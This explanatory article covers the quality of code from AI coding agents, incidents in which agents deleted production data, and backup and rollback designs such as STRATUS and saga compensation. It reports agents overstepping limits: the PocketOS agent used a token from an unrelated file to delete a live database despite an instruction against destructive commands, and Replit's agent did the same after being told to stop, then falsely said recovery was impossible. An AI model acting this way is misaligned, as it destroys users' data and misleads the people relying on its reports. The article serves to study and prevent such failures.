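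Devin showed a similar pattern in the data that Rahman and colleagues used. Across all projects, later commits modified 51.7% of Devin's pull requests within 30 days, compared with 46.0% of human ones. In the 31 projects that contained both, later commits modified a smaller share of Devin's pull requests than of human ones. Rahman and colleagues also re-ran another of Kraishan's measures, the number of later commits to a change's most-edited file relative to the size of the change. After accounting for the project, they found no detectable difference between any agent and people.

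The researchers did not repeat the revert-rate analysis, so Devin's 14.5% revert rate may still reflect a real problem. They also could not test the higher odds of a fix, because their data recorded any later modification, including harmless ones, and did not identify verified fixes. With only 31 shared projects, they could detect a difference between Devin and people in how soon code changed only if it was about threefold or larger.

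Treating every line of code as independent can also exaggerate how certain a difference is, because lines in the same project often change together. One pull request contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the sample. Rahman and colleagues compared Devin with people across projects in 22 ways. Fifteen of these analyses found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code when every line was treated as independent, but only three did after allowing for lines in the same project changing together, about as many as would be expected by chance.

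Of the two studies, the one by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues provides better evidence on how agents compare with people, because they checked the fixes and compared changes within projects. Their result also doesn't contradict a low revert rate for Codex, since maintainers can revert few of an agent's changes and still have to repair more of them.

The studies' findings also seem to conflict on who maintains agents' code. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of the later commits that modified it, although agents wrote 69.6% of the verified fixes. Rahman and colleagues counted every kind of modification, such as adding a feature or tidying the layout, over at least five months. A manager who read only the figure for fixes might conclude that agents maintain their own code and budget too little staff time.

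### Code from later agents

The agent changes in both studies date from July 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much more capable models. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) provides some newer evidence. From May 2025 to May 2026, Xia and Miller tracked each line added in 182 public projects until a later commit changed or deleted it.

Overall, later commits changed or deleted agents' lines at about the same rate as human lines, but they made corrective changes, including bug fixes, security fixes and reverts, to agents' lines at 1.49 times the human rate. By 180 days after merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. The estimated revert rate for agents' lines was 1.42 times the human rate, but the confidence interval, 0.57 to 3.54, is too wide to show whether projects revert newer agents' code more often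 than people's.

The finding of a higher correction rate depends on correctly identifying why someone changed a line. Xia and Miller sorted commits by file type and message wording, and used a language model for unclear cases. One of them checked 100 labels by hand and found very close agreement. But Rahman and colleagues, using their own older data, found that the direction of the result depended on the labelling method. The rate of corrective changes to agents' code was 0.68 times the human rate with keyword rules and 1.37 times with language models. Neither difference was statistically significant.

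One commit in the data had the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". Keyword rules counted it as a repair because of the word "fix", but two of three language models classified it as an improvement to existing code. If agents and people word their messages differently, this kind of error can create or hide a difference between them.

The study also required each of the 182 projects to have at least three months of agents' pull requests. This excluded teams that disliked an agent's results and gave it up after a few weeks, so the figures may make agents look better than they are. The study pools results from the whole year, so it can't show whether 2026 models needed fewer corrections than 2025 models. Its results and the verified fixes from the earlier period make it plausible that agents' code has a moderately higher repair rate, but the evidence on reverts is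 still too weak to support a general claim.

### A company that doubled its output

Public projects may review code differently from companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. About 90% carried the company's label for AI-written work.

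The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include comments. People commented on about 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half.

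Reverts increased more slowly than output. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's pull requests grew 1.8-fold and their reverts 1.4-fold. For example, a developer who used to open 100 pull requests, including five reverts, would now open 180, including seven. The share of reverts would fall from 5% to 3.9%.

This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had begun approving many changes that immediately broke the product, reverts should have risen faster than output. But fewer people were reading the code, so a subtle error such as the wrongly priced mugs could remain for months without adding to the number of reverts. Teams may also have begun to repair faulty changes that they would once have reverted, since an agent can write a fix quickly.

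The company's revert data gives the number of reverts each developer submitted. It doesn't include which changes were reverted, so we can't tell from it whether AI-written changes failed more often than others.

Bug fixes grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole. AI may have introduced more bugs, or developers may finally have had time to repair old ones. Without access to the company's issue tracker, He and colleagues couldn't tell which. In the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code, but their likelihood of opening a new feature rose by nearly as much. That suggests they were busier in general, although this comparison couldn't link a fix to the change that had caused the fault.

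He et al. conclude that they cannot rule out a loss of quality, since their data leave out production incidents and how hard the code will be to maintain. The decline in human review is a reason to keep studying quality. Among the public projects that Xia and Miller studied, those that merged more pull requests without review also tended to change or delete agents' code sooner relative to human code. For each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges, the rate at which agents' code was changed or deleted, relative to the rate for human code, was about 6% higher. This is only a correlation, and the six project characteristics they tested together explained just 6% of the variation between projects.

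### The dispute over Amazon's retail outages

Readers can learn little about the worst failures from averages over thousands of pull requests, because a single faulty change can take down a whole service. In March 2026, the Financial Times linked AI-assisted changes to outages in Amazon's retail business and reported new approval rules for such changes. Amazon disputed the report and denied introducing such rules. The retail outages were separate from the incident in Amazon's cloud business in which the Kiro coding tool deleted an AWS environment.

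The term "AI-assisted" can describe code that an agent wrote and nobody read, or a change that an engineer made after asking a chatbot for advice. An outage could follow either one without the AI's contribution being the cause. To determine whether it was, an outsider would need to see the faulty change behind each outage and know who or what wrote it, who approved it and how engineers restored the service.

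Requiring a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change could catch more faults, but it could also add to approval fatigue at a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where the load on each reviewer had already doubled.

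## Production data deleted by agents, and how it was recovered

Reverting a change restores old code but not lost data. When an agent deletes a live database, recovery depends on backups made beforehand, either by a person or automatically on a schedule. The best-documented case happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records.

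### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On April 24, 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should not reach customers. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

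According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the test system's login details. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage rented from the hosting company Railway. This required an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program to give commands to another service. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and says he did not know it could also delete storage.

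The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the volume's ID and the instruction to delete. Railway's system accepted the token and immediately deleted the volume, which held PocketOS's live database. By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's documentation page *Backups* states, in one line of a list of limitations, that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. These backups are snapshots that share unchanged data with the original and store only the differences. They are quick to make and take up little space, but they cannot protect against the loss of the storage they share. The most recent other copy Crane could find was three months old.

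When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked whether the live system used the same volume. Much of the press called this reply a confession, but like an agent's reasoning traces, it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a language model produces such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. The reply also quoted a standing instruction not to run destructive commands unless asked. The instruction was only text in the model's input, and no software enforced it.

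Railway confirms the central facts, including the token and the request. Crane is the only source for what the agent was doing beforehand and what it wrote afterwards.

### What PocketOS got back

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. He had restored the three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. People were arriving to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Newer customers were missing from the database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

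Many articles describe only this stage. Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that data from the months since the old backup was permanently lost. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, also still lists significant data loss.

Both are out of date, because Railway recovered the data that weekend. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's post announcing the recovery. Railway's own statement is in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back up "with all their data".

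PocketOS and Railway agree that PocketOS got its data back about two days after losing it, but the claim that nothing is missing comes from Railway. Tom's Hardware says the data was recovered "apparently in full", while PC Gamer's *Here we go again* says that Railway recovered "a more recent backup". A backup from Friday morning, for example, would lack Friday afternoon's bookings, and neither company has published the time of the copy. Abdelwahab also does not say which copy was restored. He explains that the request had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails.

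*'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper also gives a figure of 30 minutes, counted from when he and Crane connected. But Crane wrote in his first post that he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion, and he quoted Cooper's astonished reply, so it is unclear when the half-hour began. Either way, PocketOS spent most of the two days waiting for somebody with the knowledge and authority to restore the data. A published emergency contact might have saved its customers more trouble than a faster backup system.

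### Data that only seemed to be gone

A similar false alarm occurred in July 2025 on Replit, a service for building software with an AI agent. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, said that Replit's agent had deleted a live database during a coding experiment. Lemkin wrote at the time that he had told the agent to make no further changes. When he asked whether the data could be restored, the agent said it was impossible. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked.

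Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The report that the agent falsely said the data could not be recovered comes from Lemkin's posts. Such a mistake is dangerous because someone who believes the data are gone may start again on the same system and overwrite whatever was left. The agent had no special knowledge of Replit's backups, so its answer was another guess, and Lemkin could test it only because he could run the rollback himself.

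In March 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online course community DataTalks.Club, lost his site during a server move. Claude Code had run commands in Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud servers from a written description, and the commands deleted the live database and its backups. According to Grigorev, Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that his control panel did not show and restored the database about a day later. By contrast, OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) lists the records as lost.

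In all three cases the data still existed, although the most obvious source of information, either a control panel or the agent itself, indicated that it was gone. The practical lesson is to stop writing to the affected system and contact the host before rebuilding anything. The owners were also lucky, because none of them, except perhaps Lemkin, had planned to rely on the copy that restored their data. A host that keeps hidden copies for its own emergencies has not promised customers access to them.

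### What the token allowed

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that every token had full power over everything in the account. Abdelwahab replied that Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace (a team's area), one project or one environment within a project. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required.

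Railway and Crane both have a point, because a credential can limit where a program may act or what it may do there. Railway's narrower tokens set the first kind of limit, so a token for the staging environment alone should have failed when the agent tried to delete a live volume. Crane wanted the second kind, such as a token that could only change web domains. According to Abdelwahab, only a separate login method for outside apps has permissions that specific. An agent with a token for the live environment could therefore still have deleted the database, even if the token's owner needed it only for domains.

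Crane later accepted part of the blame. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that PocketOS's mistake was "having a production key on our computer". An agent that runs on a programmer's machine can usually read the same files as the programmer, including any keys stored there.

Railway now recommends that agents connect through a service that offers a fixed set of tools and issues short-lived tokens after a browser login. This limits what an agent can do through the service, but an agent that finds an old token in a file can still send a request directly, as the one at PocketOS did. Abdelwahab's claim that the service makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong, and the old tokens have to be revoked as well.

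Some services do not offer narrow credentials. *Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) explains that any password for Prisma Postgres, his company's database service, lets its holder read and change the whole database. The password cannot be made read-only or limited to certain tables, and creating a new one does not disable the old one. Datta was writing after an October 2026 incident in which intruders may have obtained customers' stored passwords from Railway. Railway responded by cancelling all older tokens. Narrow, short-lived credentials limit the damage a thief can do as well as the damage from a mistaken agent.

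Amazon's explanation for the December 2025 Kiro incident at AWS also centres on permissions. The Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that engineers had let the tool work on a live system and that it chose to delete and recreate the environment. The interruption lasted about 13 hours. Amazon called this user error rather than AI error. It said an engineer had broader permissions than intended, the same thing could have happened with any tool, and the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one region.

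The two accounts are compatible. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to do it, if the newspaper's sources are right. Publicly, the claim about permissions rests only on Amazon's statement, and the claim about the agent's choice only on unnamed employees. The reported harm was an interruption rather than lost data, possibly because software can rebuild servers and settings from a written description, though not customer records.

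Permissions protect live data better than labels do. According to a July 2026 report, an agent mistook a live database for a test one. *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* (Tokar, 2026) describes how an engineer at the code-hosting company GitLab made a similar mistake in 2017, deleting the live database while trying to empty a copy. If the credential for the test system cannot open the live system, neither a person nor an agent can do harm by confusing the two.

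### A delay before deletion

Anyone who deleted a Railway volume from the company's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion. The volume disappeared from view, but Railway did not erase the data until the 48 hours had passed. The older route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added the delay to that route and for backups.

Delaying permanent deletion is the cheapest of the protections described here. It needs no second copy, loses no recent data and lets the owner undo the deletion in minutes, but it works only if someone notices in time. In a forum thread, *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, a customer whose subscription had lapsed in mid-March 2026 asked for files that had since disappeared. A Railway employee explained that the company permanently removes a deleted volume's data after 48 hours. Data deleted at 4 p.m. on a Friday would be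 gone by 4 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

The delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume. Another Railway customer, docrocket-mad, reported in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that a command inside the database had removed the tables holding an active business's bookings and financial records. The volume was still in place, so there was no deleted volume to restore. The customer cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same help. Someone whom the forum does not mark as staff replied that Railway's safeguards did not extend to commands inside a database and that nothing could be done without backups.

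Railway's support staff gave much the same answer earlier in 2026 in *Production PostgreSQL data accidentally deleted*, telling a customer who had lost every record that no system-level backup existed. This is hard to reconcile with Abdelwahab's statement that Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not a customer sets any up. Perhaps the company uses those copies only when a whole volume or data centre is lost. Customers who read about PocketOS should not count on the same recovery. It is unclear from either forum thread whether an agent or a person ran the command.

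### Snapshots, change logs and 50 lost minutes

A company choosing backups has to decide the longest stretch of recent work it could lose, called the recovery point objective, and how long it could manage without the system, called the recovery time objective. The two can differ widely. A payroll office might manage for a day without its database but be unable to tolerate losing an hour's changes to bank details. A weather site could lose a day of old readings more easily than an hour of service.

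If snapshots are the only backup, data written since the latest one can't be recovered. Suppose a rental company takes a steady 120 bookings an hour and saves a snapshot every hour. If an agent deletes the database at 14:50 and the latest snapshot is from 14:00, the company loses the 100 bookings taken since then. If the agent had deleted it at 14:59, the company would have lost 118.

Many databases write each change to a log as they make it. If the company keeps those log files, it can also recover changes made after the 14:00 snapshot. It loads the snapshot and then repeats the logged changes in order, stopping just before the deletion. The log contains the deletion too, so repeating all of it would delete the database again.

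How much this saves depends on where the log is. If it sits on the deleted volume, it is lost as well. If the database sends it elsewhere once a minute, up to a minute of changes may not have left yet. For the 14:50 deletion, the possible results are:

| What the company had | State it can restore | Bookings lost |
|---|---|---|
| A daily snapshot, taken at midnight | 00:00 | 1,780 |
| Hourly snapshots | 14:00 | 100 |
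| Hourly snapshots and a log on the same volume | 14:00 | 100 |
| Hourly snapshots and a log sent elsewhere every minute | 14:49 or later | 2 at most |
| Delayed deletion, noticed in time | 14:50 | 0 |

If the company can tolerate losing at most 15 minutes of data, hourly snapshots alone are too infrequent, but adding the log that it sends elsewhere meets the limit. Without the log, it would need a snapshot at least every 15 minutes. The log does not reduce downtime, however. Suppose staff take 10 minutes to notice the deletion, 20 to reach someone who can restore the database, 30 to load the snapshot and repeat the logged changes, and 15 to check the result. The company is offline for 75 minutes and misses about 150 new bookings, which no backup will contain.

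Railway sells both snapshots and change-log recovery. It takes automatic snapshots at most once a day and keeps daily ones for six days, weekly ones for 27 days and monthly ones for 89 days. Someone who discovers a faulty deletion after ten days must therefore use a weekly or monthly snapshot. Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery* describes change-log recovery for Postgres and MySQL. For MySQL, the system saves a full copy each day, sends off the log every minute and keeps both for seven days. For Postgres, the customer can go back about four weeks.

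Railway builds a second database beside the first and replays the logged changes up to a moment the customer chooses. The original stays unchanged, so if people have kept using it, staff can copy only the missing rows into it. For MySQL, the customer chooses a time to the second, and the restore excludes everything that happened within that second. If the deletion ran at 14:50:07, the right choice is 14:50:07. Somebody needs to know that time, and an audit log can provide it.

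The method covers nothing from before the customer switched it on, and it can fail without anyone noticing. If the place where Postgres sends its log stays unreachable for long enough, Railway's software starts discarding log files to keep the live database running, and customers can no longer restore to some of the moments they thought were covered. With MySQL, a restore that needs a missing file stops rather than produce a database with silent gaps.

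According to Tokar, GitLab found in 2017 that several of its backup systems were unusable, and a snapshot that happened to be six hours old saved the company. Backups listed in a control panel may no longer exist or work, so a trial restoration is the only way to confirm that they are usable and learn how long they take to load.

### Copies out of the agent's reach

An agent that mistakenly deletes a database may also delete its backup if the same credential can delete both. Railway keeps the change log in a separate storage area, so the log remains intact if the database's volume is lost. But that storage area belongs to the same customer, and the restored database receives a password that can read and change the log. A token for the whole account, like the one at PocketOS, may be able to access both the volume and the log.

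The stronger arrangement is to keep backups in a separate account, ideally at another company, with its own login that neither programmers nor their agents have. The live system can add copies to this account but cannot delete or alter them. If an agent with full control of the hosting account destroyed every server in it, the backups would still be there.

In 2024, Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, in an incident that didn't involve AI. The deletion also removed the duplicates Google kept in more than one region. UniSuper recovered from a backup at another company, without which it would have lost everything it stored on Google Cloud, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024). Duplicates of this kind protect against a broken machine because each copies the other's changes, but for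 the same reason they don't protect against deletions.

Keeping a backup with another provider also helps when the data are intact but inaccessible. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Google blocked Railway's account in May 2026, taking the company offline. Customers who kept all their backups at Railway would have had to wait for access to them.

Separate copies cost money, and restoring a large database from one is slow because the data has to move between companies. For a small business, the sensible combination is probably delayed deletion for common mistakes, a change log for mistakes inside the database, and a daily copy stored elsewhere for other mistakes.

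### Why nobody knows how often this happens

The cases since July 2025 show that agents can delete live data, but not how often they do. Calculating a rate would require a count of deletions and a count of the sessions in which a deletion could have happened, and neither count exists.

The deletions that become public are the striking ones. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all run businesses and told their own stories, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the time Leib wrote about it. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the edit of a television programme, which also makes a good story. A programmer who deletes a volume through an agent and restores it from Railway's website ten minutes later has little reason to post about it. Large companies have reason to keep quiet, and the AWS case became public only because employees spoke to a newspaper.

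The number of sessions is just as hard to find. It should include only sessions in which an agent could have deleted live data, which excludes an agent editing a file on a laptop with no access keys. No AI company or host publishes that number. Even owners may not know whether their agents could delete live data, as Crane did not know what his token could do.

If the public learned of six deletions, the risk could be high enough that a company should not use agents on live systems, or low enough that it could reasonably accept it. Six deletions would be a rate of one in 10,000 if agents had the power to delete live data in 60,000 sessions, and one in a million if they had it in six million. If owners report only one deletion in 50, the true count is 300, and the two rates become one in 200 and one in 20,000.

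A host could narrow this range considerably. Railway can see every deletion request and how many customers undo a deletion within 48 hours, and it could at least separate requests made through its service for agents from those made on its website. Requests sent with an ordinary token would still be hard to attribute to an agent or a person, since Abdelwahab says Railway's system handled the request from PocketOS's agent just as it would have handled one from a person's script.

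## Agents that undo their own steps

After the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, a person had to find a usable copy of the data and restore it. Some researchers are building agents that record their own actions and reverse them when a task goes wrong, but this is a small part of the research on agents. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. It found that researchers concentrate more on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering when it is wrong, and it calls rollback "the rarest capability".

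One of the more developed designs is STRATUS, a research system that repairs faults in cloud services.

### How STRATUS repairs a fault

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among four agents. A detection agent watches for failures, and a diagnosis agent looks for their location and cause. Neither can change the system. A mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and an undo agent reverses the repair if it fails. A fixed program, rather than a language model, decides which agent runs next, and only one agent at a time may make changes.

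Suppose a wrong network setting breaks an online shop's checkout, but the mitigation agent attributes the failure to the software version and installs another. STRATUS records each change it makes on a stack, a list in which the newest entry comes off first. Each entry holds the action and the earlier state of the component it altered. When the new version doesn't help, the undo agent restores the recorded states one by one, from the newest change back to the first, because later changes may depend on earlier ones.

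The undo agent follows this list mechanically, and Chen and colleagues admit it is "arguably not intelligent". They keep it separate so that they can later try letting a language model choose which steps to undo. An advantage of the current design is that a model that has just misjudged a repair can't also misjudge its reversal.

Restoring an earlier state is fairly easy in Kubernetes, the cloud software STRATUS works with. An operator describes the state they want, such as three running copies of the checkout service, and Kubernetes keeps making changes until the system matches. The agent can undo a change by resubmitting the earlier description.

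STRATUS blocks commands that it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones it can. For example, it turns a file deletion into a move to a backup volume, and it refuses to delete a namespace, which groups a project's components under one name. It also bans commands that chain several operations, because software can check a single command more reliably. These protections cover only commands that pass through its filter, so a direct request like the one at PocketOS could bypass them.

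### The rule against making things worse

Chen and colleagues' main safety rule is that a repair must not leave the system in a worse state than before. To apply it, STRATUS calculates a severity score from the number of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines, each with its own weight. A complete crash has infinite severity. The mitigation agent records the state of the system, runs up to 20 commands and compares the scores:

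**keep the repair if severity after ≤ severity before; otherwise undo it**

The severity score may rise during a repair. In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves work off a faulty machine, and severity rises from 12 to 18 and then falls to 9. STRATUS keeps that repair. In another, the agent installs a bad software version and severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so the undo agent returns the system to its earlier state, where severity was 15.

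Chen and colleagues prove that, under this rule, no state visible to the other agents is worse than the one in which STRATUS found the system. The proof doesn't cover what customers experience while the bad version is running, when severity is 30 and shoppers face a worse outage than the one the agent was trying to fix. The 20-command limit restricts how much the agent can do before the comparison but not how long it takes, since a single command can run for a long time.

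The proof also assumes that undoing a repair restores the earlier state exactly and that nobody else changes the system in the meantime. STRATUS can make its own agents take turns, but an engineer working on the same outage might correct a setting by hand during the agent's repair. The undo agent could then overwrite her correction with the older state on its stack.

Harm that doesn't affect the score can also go undetected. A repair that caused a pricing error like the one with the mugs described earlier would raise no alert, so it could still pass. Before it stops, STRATUS therefore checks whether user requests succeed and whether the system's components are healthy, in addition to checking the original alert. In one test problem, a service had started with the wrong program. Every component looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed, so the agent kept working until the errors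 stopped. It can also notify a person that it has finished or needs help.

### What undo added in the tests

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two collections of planted faults in emulated cloud systems. Using GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, STRATUS repaired nine of the 13 faults in AIOpsLab (69%) and nine of the 18 in ITBench (50%). The best competing agents repaired 46% and 9%, respectively. STRATUS was slower and more expensive because it often tried again. On AIOpsLab it averaged 812 seconds and $0.88 per problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for the nearest competitor.

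They also ran it with undo switched off, so that each new attempt started from whatever the last one had left behind, and with only one attempt allowed:

| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab, faults repaired of 13 | ITBench, faults repaired of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Retries with undo | 9 | 9 |
| Retries without undo | 3 | 9 |
| One attempt | 2 | 2 |

In AIOpsLab, retrying helped very little unless the agent first removed the effects of its failed attempt. Undo made no difference in ITBench, largely because restarting the affected component removed the planted fault in eight of the problems, so the agent could succeed without making risky changes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults, such as a wrong setting that persists after a restart.

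The evidence for undo therefore consists of six extra repairs in an emulated cloud. A newer model might choose the right repair the first time more often, so it is unclear how much it would gain from undo. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of cloud research, the evidence for rollback and several other practices for running agents also comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds, with little from the field.

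### From database transactions to sagas

STRATUS borrows its rule from the database transaction, which groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a bank moves $100 between two accounts and its computer fails after the withdrawal but before the deposit, the database cancels the withdrawal. Other users never see the $100 missing from both accounts.

Databases often achieve this by locking the records involved until the transaction ends. That works for a transfer that takes a fraction of a second, but an airline won't lock a seat for an hour while an agent compares hotels. Some protocols make several systems commit their changes together, but Chang and Geng (2025) note in *SagaLLM* that these require more coordination and can leave agents waiting when the outcome is uncertain.

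Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga pattern in 1987 for such long-running work. Each of its smaller transactions becomes final on completion. If T stands for a transaction and C for its compensation, a saga that fails at the fourth step runs like this:

**T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄ fails, C₃, C₂, C₁**

No company has to hold a lock for the whole chain, but outsiders can see and act on the unfinished work. For example, the airline might turn another traveller away from a full flight, then get a seat back an hour later when a booking is undone.

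### A trip that fails at the hotel

In a hypothetical case, an agent books a $420 flight, charges the customer's card and emails her that the trip is confirmed. It then tries to book the hotel, which is full. The agent can't find another one, so it runs the compensations, starting with the email:

| Order of reversal | Original step | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emailed a confirmation | Email a correction | Two emails, and whatever she did after reading the first |
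| 2 | Charged $420 to her card | Refund $420 | A charge and a refund on her statement |
| 3 | Booked the flight | Cancel it | A $30 cancellation fee |

Even though the saga has run correctly, someone still has to pay the $30 fee. The travel company pays it if the agent refunds the full $420, but if the agent refunds $390, the customer pays for a trip the agent failed to arrange. The program can't work out the right refund from the original charge, so a person has to decide who pays before writing the compensation.

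The email is harder to put right. In the 20 minutes before the correction arrives, the customer may have bought a non-refundable train ticket to the airport or told a client that she is coming. The correction prevents further mistakes, but she will still have paid for the ticket. The company can offer to reimburse her only if she gets in touch, because the agent's log doesn't include what she did.

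Strict reverse order can also make the email problem worse. The agent sends the correction first, and if that email promises a refund that then fails, both emails are wrong. Neither the refund nor the cancellation depends on the email, so the agent could send the correction last. Better still, it could hold the confirmation until the hotel is booked, so that no correction would be needed.

The saga formula skips the fourth step's compensation on the assumption that a failed step leaves nothing behind. But if the hotel's website stops responding during the booking, the agent can't tell whether it has a room. The sample travel agent in Restate's *Rollback on Failures*, documentation for software that runs multi-step tasks, handles this case by adding each cancellation to the undo list before attempting the booking. A rollback then also cancels any booking whose outcome is unknown, so the cancellation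 has to work safely even if the booking never existed.

### Who writes the compensating step

Developers of ordinary software can write a compensation for every step because they know the steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. In Chang and Geng's SagaLLM, a language model plans the task and works out how to reverse each step. This lets the system use tools for which nobody has written a compensation, but the model can choose the wrong way to reverse a step. For example, it might offset the card charge with a travel voucher, or try to cancel the flight using the hotel's reference number.

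In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) let a tool's author specify how to reverse its actions. The author of a flight-booking tool can state in its description that the cancellation tool reverses it, and every agent that uses the booking tool can then use that information. RAC also places software between the agent and its tools to log each call with its inputs and results. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and reverses everything. It can take the flight's confirmation number from the log, so the agent doesn't have to keep track of it.

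If a tool's author hasn't declared a compensation, RAC uses a language model to look for one. If the model can't find one, RAC treats the action as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because stopping with an error would block many harmless actions that have no compensation, such as printing text. In the failed trip, however, RAC could refund the card, cancel the flight and finish while the customer still believed she was going. To prevent this, the email tool's author would have to declare a correction message as its compensation.

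A compensation can also fail, which in Perera and colleagues' pseudocode ends the rollback and sends the user an error report. If the refund failed, the flight would stay booked until a person dealt with it.

### How Robust Agent Compensation performed

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and ordinary agents in simulated customer service and planning tasks, mostly using the model Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran each problem three times. In customer service, both RAC and SagaLLM succeeded in at least 97% of runs, but the benchmark also counts a run as a success if the agent properly declines the task, for instance by passing it to a person. In the telecoms cases, RAC completed the task in 99% of runs and SagaLLM in 2%.

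The systems differed most clearly on three problems with failures that the instructions hadn't mentioned. RAC succeeded in eight of nine runs and SagaLLM in four. An ordinary agent succeeded in three when its instructions explained how to recover, and in none when they didn't. In an extra test without the usual limits, SagaLLM kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations.

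In one of the three problems, which closely resembles the failed trip, the agent has to book flights for three people. The third booking always fails, and the agent must then cancel the other two. RAC managed this in two of three runs. When Perera and colleagues switched to the more advanced GPT-5.4, all four systems failed every run. They suspect that the model made things up, but say they would need more results to draw firm conclusions.

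These tests don't settle whether tool authors write better compensations than models, because RAC used a language model to find the compensations in most of them. On seven problems, Perera and colleagues also tried RAC with compensations specified by hand, and both versions succeeded in every run reported for that comparison. RAC's advantage over SagaLLM therefore comes more from reversing logged actions than from who wrote the compensations.

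The SagaLLM results may also be too low, because Perera and colleagues couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to run, received no reply from its developers, and repaired it themselves. For payments, declared compensations still seem the safer choice, because a person can check and test them before an agent uses the tool.

### Restoring the agent and its files together

A compensation offsets an action's effects on the world but leaves the agent's memory unchanged. Resetting the agent clears its memory but leaves those effects in place, as the double refund example showed. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents software for long engineering tasks that restores both the agent's memory and its working files. Each time the agent makes a decision, the software saves a checkpoint of its context and files. If the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and writes a note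 about what went wrong. The software then restores the context and files from that checkpoint and adds the note.

In one test, an agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and catalogue a set of files, leaving six deliberately damaged files unchanged. It used a wrong setting, and the catalogue program replaced all six with valid images. An agent that carried on from there tried to recreate the damaged files but couldn't match the originals. Another started over after each failure, which restored the files but discarded the library repairs, and it failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the cataloguing, kept its repairs and used the right setting.

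Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 82 tasks that they adapted from existing benchmarks, using GPT-5.4. They also removed parts of it to measure what each contributed:

| What the agent could do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue without rewinding | 62.2% |
| Restore files and context, with a note | 87.8% |
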